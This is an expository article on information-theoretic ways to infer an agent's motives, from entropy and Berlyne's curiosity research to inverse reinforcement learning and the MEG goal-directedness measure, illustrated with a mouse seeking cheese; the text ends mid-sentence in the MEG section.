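# Mapping an agent's motives with information theory

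## What it means to measure a motive in bits

Information theory is the mathematics of uncertainty that the engineer Claude Shannon published in 1948 to analyse communication. Researchers soon applied it to behaviour, partly in the hope of learning what an agent (a person, an animal, a robot, a program) is after from what it does and how predictably it does it. Several fields study this question under different names. Psychologists measured the uncertainty that makes people curious. Economists model what a decision maker will give up to find something out before choosing. Neuroscientists estimate how closely an animal's choices, or the firing of its neurons, depend on one thing and not another. AI researchers score how well a supposed goal predicts a trained system's actions. These fields share many formulas but agree much less on what "motive" means.

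### What "motive" can refer to

Suppose a mouse turns left and eats a piece of cheese. Its motive could mean its goal, the outcome its behaviour tends towards, which here is the cheese. It could also mean a drive such as hunger, which can differ in strength between mice with the same goal. One mouse might cross an electrified floor to reach the cheese when another would not. "Motive" can also mean the reason that explains the act, for example that the mouse smelled cheese on the left and wanted some. That explanation can be false even when the mouse gets the cheese, for instance if it always turns left. Finally, the word can refer to a felt want, such as a craving, if mice experience such things.

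People's motives and behavior do not always match. A smoker who craves a cigarette but does not light one has a desire that her choices don't show. A commuter who drives to his old office by mistake behaves very regularly but has no goal of getting there. Nobody observes motives directly, so psychologists infer them from questionnaires, effort, skin conductance or brain activity. An information measure is another way to infer motives, but it uses only the probabilities of an agent's actions in given circumstances. Those probabilities are most directly evidence of goals. Inferring the strength of a drive from them requires further assumptions, and they provide almost no evidence of feelings.

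### The mouse and the formulas

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), an AI research paper, gives an example small enough to compute by hand. A mouse starts at the centre of a grid. A block of cheese is to its left or right with equal probability, and the mouse can tell which. The mouse then moves left or right, going towards the cheese 80% of the time. $S$ is the cheese's position and $D$ is the mouse's move.

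A **policy** gives the probability of each action in each situation:

$$\pi(d \mid s) = P(D = d \mid S = s)$$

For this mouse, $\pi(\text{left} \mid \text{cheese left}) = 0.8$ and $\pi(\text{left} \mid \text{cheese right}) = 0.2$.

Now imagine an observer who watches the mouse but cannot see the cheese. Half the time the cheese is on the left and the mouse goes left with probability 0.8; the other half, with probability 0.2. Overall it goes left half the time, and the observer might as well be watching coin tosses. **Entropy** puts a number on that, as the average uncertainty of a variable:

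$$H(D) = -\sum_d p(d)\,\log_2 p(d)$$

With two moves of probability 0.5, the sum is 1 bit, the uncertainty of one fair coin toss. *Statistical Information and Uncertainty*, a critique of how experimental psychologists have used the theory, explains that the formula uses a logarithm because psychologists want a measure that adds up over independent events, whereas independent probabilities multiply. Two mice moving independently can produce four equally likely pairs of moves, for which the formula gives 2 bits.

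If the observer can see the cheese as well, the moves become easier to guess. **Conditional entropy** is the uncertainty about one variable that remains, on average, once the observer knows another:

$$H(D \mid S) = -\sum_s p(s) \sum_d \pi(d \mid s)\,\log_2 \pi(d \mid s)$$

A move towards the cheese has probability 0.8 and contributes $0.8 \times 0.32$ bits, and a move away from it contributes $0.2 \times 2.32$ bits. The total is 0.72 bits wherever the cheese lies. MacDermott and colleagues use this quantity as the entropy of a policy, which is the uncertainty of an agent's decisions given what the agent can observe. They use natural logarithms, which give the answer in nats, so their figure for the same mouse is 0.50 nats (1 bit is about 0.69 nats).

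Seeing the cheese has therefore removed 0.28 of the original 1 bit. That difference is the **mutual information** between the cheese's place and the move, or how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other on average:

$$I(S;D) = H(D) - H(D \mid S)$$

It is symmetric. An observer who saw only the mouse would learn 0.28 bits about where the cheese was.

The **Kullback-Leibler divergence** compares two probability distributions, and gives the average extra cost of predicting with $q$ when $p$ is true:

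$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_d p(d)\,\log_2 \frac{p(d)}{q(d)}$$

Someone who knows where the cheese is but predicts the mouse's moves as if they were coin tosses loses an average of 0.28 bits per move. This equals the mutual information because mutual information is the average divergence between the distribution of moves given the cheese's location and the overall distribution of moves, which here is the same as a coin toss's. Unlike mutual information, the divergence depends on the order of its terms, so predicting a fair coin as if it were this mouse loses 0.32 bits per toss.

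Mutual information also depends on where the experimenter puts the cheese. Leave the mouse's policy alone, place the cheese on the left 90% of the time, and the figure falls from 0.28 to about 0.10 bits, since an observer can now guess most of the moves without looking. **Channel capacity** removes that dependence. It is the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can achieve:

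$$C = \max_{p(s)} I(S;D)$$

Placing the cheese in each position equally often maximizes the mutual information between cheese and move, so the capacity is the original 0.28 bits. Low mutual information can therefore result from an environment that rarely varies as easily as from a mouse that is indifferent to the cheese, which makes it hard to infer motives from mutual information alone.

None of these formulas contains anything the mouse wants. For that a modeller has to add a **utility function**, a numerical ranking of outcomes that the agent supposedly pursues:

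$$U(\text{cheese}) = +1, \qquad U(\text{no cheese}) = -1$$

The payoffs are those of MacDermott and colleagues. A perfect pursuer of this utility would go to the cheese every time, and the mouse doesn't, so the model also needs room for error. The usual device is the **softmax choice rule**, also called a Boltzmann policy, under which an agent takes better actions more often, but not always:

$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{\exp\!\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]\big)}{\sum_{d'} \exp\!\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s]\big)}$$

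The term $\mathbb{E}[U \mid d,s]$ is the agent's expected utility from action $d$ in situation $s$. The **rationality parameter** $\beta$ sets how strongly the agent favours actions of higher utility. At $\beta = 0$ the mouse moves at random. At $\beta = 1$ it finds the cheese 88% of the time, and its error rate approaches zero as $\beta$ grows. It finds the cheese 80% of the time when $1/(1 + e^{-2\beta}) = 0.8$, which gives $\beta = \ln 2$, or about 0.69.

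$\beta$ alone does not measure the strength of the mouse's drive. Doubling both payoffs halves the $\beta$ that fits the same behaviour, because the rule depends only on the product of $\beta$ and the payoffs. $\beta$ also can't distinguish a mouse that is half-hearted about cheese from a keen one with a poor sense of smell, since both go the wrong way one time in five.

### Berlyne and the study of curiosity

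Psychologists began using Shannon's formulas within a few years. *From Efficient Coding to Information Gain*, a 2020 conference abstract, lists pattern perception, the estimation of proportions and reaction times in choice tasks among the early uses. Daniel Berlyne, a psychologist who came to Stanford from Aberdeen for a fellowship in 1956–57, applied the formulas to motivation. The Stanford centre CASBS lists his 1957 paper, "Uncertainty and conflict: A point of contact between information-theory and behavior-theory concepts", on its page *Daniel Berlyne*.

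The conflict of the title is a clash between tendencies that an organism cannot act on together, such as approaching an object and running from it. Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001), in *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, set out the three requirements that Berlyne placed on a measure of it. Conflict should grow with the strength ("activation") of the competing tendencies. It should grow with their number, and it should peak when they are equally strong. Entropy meets the last two requirements and fails the first, since two feeble tendencies in balance are exactly as uncertain as two violent ones. So Berlyne multiplied entropy by the average activation:

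$$\text{conflict} = H \times \bar{a}$$

Suppose activation runs from 0 to 1, and each tendency's probability is its share of the total. Two tendencies at 0.5 have an entropy of 1 bit and a mean activation of 0.5, so the conflict is $1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. If both rise to full strength, the entropy stays at 1 bit but the conflict doubles to 1. If they are unequal, at 0.8 and 0.2, the conflict is $0.72 \times 0.5 = 0.36$. Converting activations into probabilities is an extra assumption, and Botvinick and colleagues, who wanted a measure for their own models of mental control, chose a different formula partly to avoid it. In this first attempt, the quantity in bits captured only the balance between tendencies, so their strength had to be measured separately.

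Berlyne's larger aim was to challenge the prevailing theory of motivation. Psych Web's online textbook chapter *Competence Motivation* recounts that Clark Hull, whose work dominated the field in the 1930s and 1940s, portrayed all motivation as the reduction of an uncomfortable drive. Exploration didn't fit this theory well. Berlyne (1970), in *Curiosidad y Exploracion*, the Spanish version of a 1966 article in *Science*, describes hungry rats that inspect something new before eating, and monkeys that worked for up to 19 hours to open a door and look into the next room. He distinguished two kinds of exploration. In specific exploration, an animal seeks a particular piece of information it lacks. Berlyne called the discomfort of lacking it curiosity, which resembles Hull's idea of an uncomfortable drive. In diversive exploration, a bored animal seeks stimulation from any source that offers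 about the right amount of novelty or variety.

In his account, novelty, surprise, incongruity and complexity set off exploration. He called these properties collative because they depend on comparing one stimulus with another or with what came before. He thought that information theory could help to measure them, given certain assumptions, and he suspected that they all work by producing conflict. In *Conflict and information-theory variables as determinants of human perceptual curiosity*, a 1957 experiment, he let people press a switch to see a figure for 0.14 seconds, as many times as they liked, before they asked for the next one. With this and other techniques, he found that people spend longer on the more complex or irregular of two fairly simple figures. With much more complicated figures, looking time peaked and then declined.

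The closest test of entropy itself used literary quotations. Berlyne showed people a quotation with two or three possible authors, each listed with the number of schoolteachers out of a hundred who had supposedly picked that author. People were more curious when there were three names instead of two, and when the votes were spread evenly instead of unevenly. Entropy follows the same pattern. It is 1 bit for two equally backed authors, 1.58 bits for three, and 0.72 bits for two with an 80–20 split. The result supports the direction of the effect but not the entropy formula specifically, because any measure that grows with the number and evenness of the options would also have fitted. Berlyne also reported signs that people seek less information when uncertainty and stakes become very high.

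Berlyne's experiments with rats raised a harder problem. Pressing a bar changed the light, either in a way the rats had just seen repeatedly or in a way that was new to them in that session. Rats injected with salt water pressed more for the new change, averaging 11.7 presses per training session against 4.8 for the familiar one. Rats on methamphetamine preferred the familiar change, averaging 9.0 presses against 3.9 for the new one. Berlyne proposed that a stimulus is most rewarding when it raises arousal by a moderate amount, and that a new stimulus raises it too much in an animal that is already aroused. Whether or not he was right, the two groups had different preferences even though the new change was equally new to both. To predict what an animal will work for, we would therefore need to know its state as well as how novel the stimulus is.

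A similar problem held back the wider use of information theory in psychology. Within a couple of decades psychologists were using it much less. *From Efficient Coding to Information Gain*, following the psychologist Duncan Luce, attributes this partly to the difficulty of quantifying how uncertain people feel, and partly to the difficulty of connecting uncertainty with how good or bad the outcomes are for them. Shannon had deliberately left the meaning of messages out of his theory, and this excluded their value too.

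Researchers have since tried four main ways to connect the formulas to motives. The most direct treats any variable that carries information about an agent's choices as a motive, and identifies such variables with mutual information. MacDermott and colleagues instead start from a candidate goal, and their maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better than chance that goal predicts what the agent does. In the economic theory of rational inattention, the agent pursues a reward but incurs a penalty for each unit of information it uses, which explains why it sometimes chooses badly. The fourth approach, which derives from Berlyne and now has many followers in robotics and machine learning, holds that agents seek information, or control over what they will observe, for its own sake.

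## The view that a motive is whatever carries information about choices

Suppose a researcher has no theory of what motivates a troop of monkeys. She can list candidates, such as hunger, the number of lever presses needed to get food and the presence of a rival, and record each one alongside the monkeys' choices. She then computes the mutual information between each candidate and the choices, and ranks the candidates by it. On this view, the ranking is the list of motives. For the mouse that heads for its cheese 80% of the time, the cheese's position scores $1 - 0.72 = 0.28$ bits, and the day of the week presumably scores zero.

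The method is attractive because it assumes little. The agent need not be rational or consistent, and researchers don't have to specify its utility function. Bits also give a common unit for measures as different as the number of lever presses a reward requires and the hours since the last meal, though small samples tend to inflate the scores. Mutual information also captures every form of dependence. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) point out in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* that it is zero only when two variables are entirely independent, whereas correlation mainly detects relationships in which one variable consistently rises or falls as the other increases. Berlyne, for example, found that people looked longest at figures of middling complexity. Because looking time rises and then falls as complexity increases, the correlation between them could be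 near zero, but the mutual information would not be.

Candidates often vary together, however, and then an irrelevant one can score well. Suppose the device that drops the cheese makes a click, which comes from the cheese's side 90% of the time, and the mouse ignores the click and follows its nose. The click still scores 0.17 bits, because it indicates where the cheese probably is. **Conditional mutual information** corrects for this. It measures how much a variable $A$ reduces uncertainty about the choice $D$ for an observer who already knows another variable, $B$:

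$$I(A;D \mid B) = H(D \mid B) - H(D \mid A,B)$$

The click gives an observer who already knows where the cheese is 0 bits of additional information about the choice, while the cheese's position still gives 0.10 bits to an observer who has only heard the click. The researcher can therefore remove the click from her list of possible motives.

### Hauser's test of choice models

Market researchers have used the idea for decades. Hauser (1978), in *Testing the Accuracy, Usefulness, and Significance of Probabilistic Choice Models*, treated the observable attributes of the options as information about a choice that is not yet observable. He wanted to grade models that predict probabilities when people make definite choices. Suppose a commuter has four options that look equally likely beforehand. If a model gives her a 0.7 chance of taking the bus and she takes it, the model has supplied $\log_2(0.7/0.25)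 = 1.49$ of the 2 bits that perfect knowledge would supply. If she had chosen an option that the model gave a 0.1 chance, it would have scored $-1.32$ bits.

The average of these scores over many people, divided by the initial entropy, is what Hauser called the model's usefulness, or the percentage of uncertainty that it explains. This gave a meaning to an index that modellers already used:

$$\rho^2 = 1 - \frac{L(X)}{L_0}$$

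Here $L(X)$ is the log-likelihood of the observed choices under a model with explanatory variables $X$, and $L_0$ is their log-likelihood under a null model without those variables. For the mouse the index is $1 - 0.72/1 = 0.28$, so the cheese's position explains 28% of the uncertainty about its moves. The standard chi-squared test can reject the null model, but it doesn't measure how well the better model predicts.

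Hauser added an accuracy check, which compares the information a model provides with the amount it would provide if its probabilities were correct. A model that gives the mouse an 80% chance of reaching the cheese should provide 0.28 bits per move. If the mouse gets there 95% of the time, the same predictions provide 0.58 bits. The model provides more information than expected, but the mismatch shows that its probabilities are wrong.

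He also split the explained uncertainty into steps. In a logit model, a standard model of consumer choice, he measured how much came from knowing each option's overall market share, how much more from knowing which options each person had, and how much more from the explanatory variables. Suppose half of all commuters drive, a quarter take the bus, an eighth walk and an eighth stay at home. Knowing these shares cuts the uncertainty from 2 bits to 1.75, without any information about explanatory variables such as fares or travel times. A liking for cars shared by everyone would be counted in this first step and not in the contribution of the explanatory variables.

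The logit model also makes more assumptions than the view it is used to implement here. It is the softmax rule under another name, with a utility for each option built from its attributes. A researcher with a few variables and plenty of data can estimate mutual information by counting, but with a dozen attributes she will usually need a model like this one, which reintroduces a utility function.

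### When variables act together

Suppose an animal lives near a waterhole. It goes there when it is thirsty and no rival is present, or when it is not thirsty but a rival is present, to chase the rival off. When it is thirsty and a rival is present, it feels too weak to fight and stays away. When it is not thirsty and no rival is present, it has no reason to go. Let thirst and the rival's presence each occur half the time, independently. The animal then goes half the time whether or not it is thirsty, so thirst scores 0 bits. The rival's presence scores 0 bits for the same reason. But an observer who knows both can predict every visit, so the pair scores 1 bit. A researcher who ranked motives by their individual scores would conclude that neither thirst nor rivals matter to this animal.

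Conditional scores catch this case but fail in the opposite one, where two variables carry the same information. If the click always comes from the cheese's side, an observer who knows either one learns nothing from the other:

| | Each alone | Each, given the other | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirst and rival | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Cheese and a perfectly reliable click | 0.28 bits | 0 bits | 0.28 bits |

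Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed to separate these effects. Their method, **partial information decomposition**, divides what two variables reveal about a third into redundant information ($R$), which either variable provides, unique information ($U_A$ and $U_B$), which only one provides, and synergy ($S$), which only the combination provides:

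$$I(A;D) = R + U_A$$
$$I(B;D) = R + U_B$$
$$I(A,B;D) = R + U_A + U_B + S$$

The conditional score $I(A;D \mid B)$ therefore equals $U_A + S$, which explains the table. Adding the plain scores counts redundant information twice and omits synergy, while adding the conditional scores does the reverse. If no part can be negative, the whole bit in the waterhole case is synergy, because both single scores are zero and so the redundant and unique parts must be zero too.

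The three equations have four unknowns, so in most cases they can't be solved until somebody defines redundancy. For each possible choice, Williams and Beer calculated how much each variable reduces the surprise of that choice and took the smaller figure, then averaged these figures over the choices. Critics soon found an awkward case, which Liardi and colleagues recount, and it translates easily into behaviour. Suppose a light signals whether a rat should go left or right, and an unrelated tone signals whether it should then press a lever. The rat obeys both, so it has four possible courses of action and the signals together provide 2 bits. Williams and Beer's definition divides these into 1 bit of redundant information and 1 bit of synergy, even though the signals are unrelated and one would expect each to provide 1 bit of unique information.

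Researchers have since proposed at least 19 approaches, by Liardi and colleagues' count, without agreeing on one. They are unlikely to find one that satisfies everybody. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) revisits a proof that three attractive requirements cannot all hold: Williams and Beer's original axioms, parts that are never negative, and the "identity property", which requires zero redundancy in cases like the rat's. Adding more candidates creates further problems. Three variables yield 18 parts and four yield 166. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) describes two three-source systems that have identical parts under any decomposition of the usual lattice-based kind but different total information, so the parts cannot always add up to the total.

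This is a serious difficulty for the view that motives are informative variables. The view is supposed to rank candidate motives, but when candidates interact, the ranking depends on which definition of redundancy the researcher prefers. The total information that all the candidates provide together is not in dispute.

### From correlation to influence

Even if researchers agreed on a decomposition, it would describe only a pattern of probabilities, and different mechanisms can produce the same pattern. Mutual information is also symmetric, so it cannot show whether the monkey responds to the rival or the rival to the monkey. Researchers have tried several ways to infer the direction of influence, the simplest of which uses the order of events.

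It is tempting just to ask whether one series of events predicts the next step of another. Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, objected that such a time-delayed score does not separate information that two systems exchange from information they share through a common history or common inputs. Imagine two mice in separate rooms. A bell starts them off at the same moment on the same side, and each then alternates between left and right. If the starting side was random, either mouse's last turn provides 1 bit about the other's next turn, though neither knows that the other exists. Schreiber's **transfer entropy**, which he introduced in 2000, counts only what the first series adds to the second one's own past. In the simplest case, which *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) sets out, it is

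$$T_{X \to Y} = H(Y_{t+1} \mid Y_t) - H(Y_{t+1} \mid Y_t, X_t)$$

For the alternating mice it is zero, because each mouse's next turn is fully predictable from its own last one. The formula is a conditional mutual information, and it generalises Granger causality, a test economists use to see whether one series helps to forecast another.

Transfer entropy is a conditional mutual information, so it also has the problem with synergy. *Information Flows?* (2015) gives an example of two series in which the transfer entropy is 1 bit although the first series alone does not help to predict the second. The same thing happens if a buzzer sounds at random half the time and a rat changes sides whenever it has just sounded, but otherwise stays put. The buzzer alone gives no information about where the rat will be next, but the buzzer and the rat's present side together determine it. It would be odd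 to say that the whole bit travelled from the buzzer to the rat. The paper also shows that transfer entropy can be positive when one series has no direct influence on another, which is why some researchers condition on the past of other series too.

**Directed information**, which James Massey introduced in 1990, applies the same reasoning to a whole sequence of exchanges:

$$I(X_{1:n} \to Y_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(X_{1:i}; Y_i \mid Y_{1:i-1})$$

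At each step, Massey's measure adds up how much everything in $X$ so far improves the prediction of $Y$'s next element. It obeys a conservation law, under which the mutual information between the two sequences equals the sum of the directed information in each direction. For instance, the dependence between an owner's calls and a dog's movements is the sum of a part that runs from owner to dog and a part that runs from dog to owner. *Directed information and Pearl's causal calculus* (2011) explains when directed information can substitute for an experiment. If little information runs back to the supposed causes from all the other variables in the system, then observing what follows a cause gives nearly the same probabilities as producing the cause deliberately. This condition is reasonable for a mouse that has no effect on where the experimenter puts the cheese, but much less so for two monkeys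 watching each other.

Where it fails, somebody has to intervene. Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani built intervention into their measure of **information flow** in 2008. "Imposing" a value, as *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) puts it, means reaching into the system and setting the variable. The notation $do(a)$ marks a value that the experimenter has imposed:

$$I(A \to D) = \sum_a p(a) \sum_d p(d \mid do(a)) \log_2 \frac{p(d \mid do(a))}{\sum_{a'} p(a')\, p(d \mid do(a'))}$$

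Without the $do$, this measure is ordinary mutual information, as *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) notes. Observation alone cannot separate the effect of the reliable click from that of the cheese, but intervening can. If the experimenter plays the click from a random side and leaves the cheese's location to chance, the mouse keeps following the smell, and the flow from click to move is 0 bits. If she places the cheese at random and silences the click, the flow from cheese to move is 0.28 bits. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) also gives a version of the measure that holds other variables at fixed values. That version would handle the waterhole example, where thirst has no effect on average but has a decisive one once the rival's presence or absence is fixed.

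*Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) argues that an intervention disturbs the system, so it is unclear how well the result describes the undisturbed system. A mouse that used to rely on the click may stop listening once the experimenter starts playing it at random, and the experimenter would then wrongly conclude that the click never mattered. Unlike ordinary mutual information, the flows also do not necessarily add up by a chain rule.

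One recent measure does not require choosing candidates. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), Abel, Bowling and colleagues define an agent's **plasticity** as how much its observations influence its actions. They measure it with a generalised form of Massey's directed information from observations to actions. For one move of the mouse, with the cheese's side as the only observation, plasticity is again 0.28 bits. They prove that plasticity is the mirror image of empowerment, the influence of actions on later observations, and that the sum of the two cannot exceed a fixed maximum.

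They also suggest that a system with no plasticity, such as a machine whose inputs cannot affect its outputs, is probably not an agent. That fits the view that an agent's motives are among the things it responds to. But their definition of an agent covers anything that turns a history of observations into probabilities of actions, whether or not it has a purpose, so a high score shows only that a system is responsive.

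### Information as a sign of control

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a theorem that connects responsiveness with purpose more closely. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compared two ways of bringing order to an uncertain system. An open-loop controller, such as a hand brake, acts in the same way whatever state the system is in. A closed-loop controller, such as a thermostat, first gathers information about that state. If $X$ is the system's initial state, $C$ is the controller's state, and $\Delta H$ is the amount by which the system's entropy falls, then

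$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I(X;C)$$

where $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ is the best that any open-loop controller could do. Each bit of information about the system buys at most one extra bit of order. The proof enlarges the system until it is closed, so that total entropy stays constant. A fall in the controlled part must then come either from a rise elsewhere, which a blind controller could also bring about, or from information that the controller had about the system at the start.

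Their simplest example has a system with two states and a controller that can either leave the state alone or flip it. If both states are equally likely, flipping without looking leaves the state as uncertain as before. A controller that looks first can always produce the same final state, using 1 bit of information to remove 1 bit of entropy.

The mouse fits this example. The initial state is the side the cheese is on, and the final state is whether the mouse gets it. A mouse that ignores the cheese's position finds it half the time, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the outcome. The mouse that succeeds 80% of the time leaves 0.72 bits. It has removed 0.28 bits, which equals the mutual information between its choice and the cheese's position and is the most the theorem allows.

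Touchette and Lloyd also state the result in reverse in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. A controller that reduces entropy by more than the open-loop maximum must have gathered at least as much information as the excess. This is probably the best argument for reading mutual information as a sign of purpose. If an agent reliably brings about one outcome in varied circumstances, and no fixed action would do so, its actions must depend on those circumstances, and mutual information measures that dependence in bits.

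The argument does not hold in reverse, because actions can carry information about something without controlling anything. A driver whose steering wheel has come loose still turns it with every bend, so her movements carry plenty of information about the road but have no effect on the car. A hand brake, by contrast, can stop a car from any speed without any information about the speed. Entropy also does not depend on which outcome becomes more likely. A mouse that *avoids* the cheese 80% of the time leaves the same 0.72 bits of uncertainty and scores the same 0.28 bits as one that chooses it 80% of the time, so the score cannot show whether a mouse loves cheese or fears it.

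### The fixed cheese and the lamp

If the cheese is always on the right and the mouse always fetches it, the mouse's moves have zero entropy. No variable can reduce that entropy further, so the cheese scores 0 bits. A mouse that turns right out of habit and has never noticed the cheese would produce the same record. MEG, by contrast, compares the first mouse's moves with random movement and scores that mouse at 1 bit.

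A defender of the view can reply that the experimenter should move the cheese. If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, a mouse that always finds it scores 1 bit, and a mouse that always goes the same way out of habit scores 0. This is a good reply wherever someone can run the experiment. It helps less with records of ordinary life, where the things that matter most to an agent may hardly vary. People would make great efforts to get oxygen, but almost nobody's daily choices carry information about it, because there is nearly always enough. Hauser's commuters, who all like cars, present a milder form of the same problem.

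The lamp case is harder to answer. A lamp flashes red or green at random, and the mouse always runs left at red and right at green. The lamp's colour therefore carries 1 bit of information about the mouse's choice, the maximum for a choice between two moves. Intervention confirms the link, since the mouse responds the same way when the experimenter sets the colour herself. Yet nothing here suggests that the mouse wants the lamp, or wants it to be red.

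Suppose the mouse learned this behaviour because red used to mean cheese on the left and green meant cheese on the right. During training, the lamp and the cheese each score 1 bit. The experimenter then sets the lamp's colour and the cheese's side by independent coin tosses and hides the smell of the cheese. In the first trials, before the mouse has learned of the change, the lamp still scores 1 bit, but the cheese scores 0. So the more careful causal test attributes the mouse's choices entirely to the lamp, although the mouse runs only because the lamp has led it to food before.

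If a motive is whatever sets an agent moving, then the doctor's hammer that makes a patient's knee jerk is also a motive. Most people who ask about motives want to distinguish what an agent responds to from what it is trying to get. For the mouse, they would want to know whether it stops responding to the lamp once its runs no longer end in cheese. Mutual information between the lamp and the moves doesn't measure where the moves lead, so to ask this question, someone must first propose an outcome that the mouse might be pursuing.

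## The view that a motive is the goal that best predicts behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a test of when such a proposal is justified. His *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) summarises the **intentional stance**, a strategy for predicting things by attributing beliefs and desires to them. As quoted in the post *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, the predictor treats the object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of those beliefs. Dennett counts anything that this strategy predicts successfully as an intentional system, "whatever its innards".

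On this view, we can fairly say that the mouse wants the cheese if saying so helps to predict where it goes, without looking inside the mouse. Dennett also mentions efficiency in a passage quoted in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011). He wrote that some computers are intentional systems, whether or not they really have beliefs, because adopting the intentional stance is the most efficient way to predict them.

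Information theory can measure how much a hypothesis improves prediction. A forecaster gives a probability to each possible move, and his penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability he gave to the move that happens. For the mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time, giving each side a probability of 0.5 results in a penalty of 1 bit per move. Giving the cheese's side a probability of 0.8 lowers the average penalty by 0.28 bits, to 0.72 bits per move.

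To score the hypothesis that the mouse wants the cheese, we need a rule that turns a goal into probabilities and allows for mistakes. The hypothesis alone doesn't give us the figure of 0.8, which came from watching the mouse. If we assumed the mouse was perfectly rational, we would predict that it never misses.

### The most random policy that fits

In 1957, the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed the **principle of maximum entropy**. Under this general rule, you choose the probability distribution with the highest entropy among all those that fit what you know.

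Suppose a forecaster knows only that the mouse finds the cheese 80% of the time overall, and that the cheese is on each side equally often. The mouse might find it 80% of the time whichever side it is on, or every time it is on the left and 60% of the time it is on the right. The first policy has an entropy of 0.72 bits and the second has 0.49 bits, so the principle selects the first. To choose the second, the forecaster would have to assume a difference between the two sides without evidence.

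The first policy is also the safer forecast. A forecaster who uses it loses 0.72 bits per move, whichever of the two policies the mouse follows. If he predicts with the lopsided policy instead, he loses only 0.49 bits per move when he is right. But if the mouse's policy is lopsided the other way, he will eventually see a move he had called impossible, and his loss will be infinite. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, proved a general version of this result for agents that make a series of decisions, showing that their most random policy minimises the forecaster's worst-case loss.

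### Inferring rewards from behaviour

**Inverse reinforcement learning** is the task of inferring a reward function from the behaviour of an agent that seems to be pursuing it. Many reward functions usually explain the same behaviour, and a reward of zero for everything makes any behaviour optimal. Real behaviour also contains mistakes, so it may not be optimal for any reward function of interest. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) uses the maximum entropy principle to deal with both problems, and applies the method to the routes that drivers choose.

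The method starts with a list of features the agent might care about. For a driver, these could be the minutes spent on motorways and the number of sharp turns. Many policies would produce the same average totals as the driver's, and the method selects the most random of them. This is a softmax policy whose utility is a weighted sum of the features, and the weights serve as the inferred reward. To find the weights, a program starts with a guess, computes the resulting policy, and compares that policy's totals with the driver's. It raises the weight of any feature the policy produces too little of, lowers the weight of any it produces too much of, and repeats. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this procedure also finds the weights that make the driver's behaviour most likely.

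Ziebart's 2010 version replaced ordinary entropy with **causal entropy**. This adds up the uncertainty of each action $A_t$ given only the states $S$ and actions that came before it:

$$H(A \,\|\, S) = \sum_{t} H(A_t \mid S_{1:t}, A_{1:t-1})$$

The idea comes from the same theory as Massey's directed information, and it prevents a model from assuming that the agent knows the future. Suppose a mouse can take a safe path to food worth 1, or a shortcut that is worth 5 half the time and $-5$ the other half, when there is a trap. On average the shortcut is worth 0, so the safe path is better. The earlier method weights each whole journey by the exponential of its reward. This gives the lucky journey so much weight that the model predicts the mouse will take the shortcut 96% of the time, as though the mouse could control whether there is a trap. The causal version predicts it will take the shortcut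 27% of the time.

The causal version computes the value of each action by working backwards from the last step:

$$Q_t(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(s')\big], \qquad V_t(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q_t(s,a)}$$

$$\pi_t(a \mid s) = e^{\,Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s)}$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $Q$ is the value of an action, $V$ is the value of a situation and $s'$ is the situation that follows. Ordinary planning uses almost the same equations but sets $V$ to the value of the best action. The logarithm of the sum adds some value for having several good options. If one room has one route to the cheese and another has two equally good ones, the model predicts that the mouse will enter the second room two times in three, because it treats the three routes as equally likely. A mouse that entered each room half the time would appear to dislike the second room slightly. The inferred reward therefore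 depends on this assumption as well as on the behaviour.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on a simulated helicopter, using five noisy demonstrations of hovering. An earlier method looked for a cost function that made the demonstrations optimal. It learned to fly badly because no optimal flight matched the demonstrations. The new method learned a cost function whose best controller hovered better than the demonstrations. In his 2010 thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart also predicted routes from over 100,000 miles of taxi driving. In 2022, Gleave and Toyer called the method the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers still extend it; *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), for example, extends it to very large populations of interacting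 agents.

### Building MEG

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the goal that best fits an agent's behaviour, but even that goal may fit poorly. The method would produce weights even for a mouse that wandered at random. MacDermott and colleagues adapted Ziebart's method into MEG, which measures how well a goal fits. Calculating MEG takes four steps, which we can illustrate with the mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time.

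First, fix a utility function. Here it is $+1$ for getting the cheese and $-1$ for missing it.

The second step is to find the most random policy for each average utility a mouse could achieve. A mouse that always misses the cheese gets $-1$ and one that never misses gets $+1$. For any value in between, the most random policy finds the cheese equally often on both sides. These most random policies are the softmax policies, with a different rationality parameter $\beta$ for each average utility. Including all of them means a mouse does not have to be good at finding cheese to count as pursuing it.

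The third step is to keep the policy that best predicts the mouse's moves. This policy finds the cheese 80% of the time, with $\beta = \ln 2$ and an average utility of 0.6. The log probability it assigns to the mouse's moves averages $-0.50$ nats.

Fourth, subtract the score of a forecaster who guesses at random, which is $\ln \tfrac{1}{2} = -0.69$ nats. The result is

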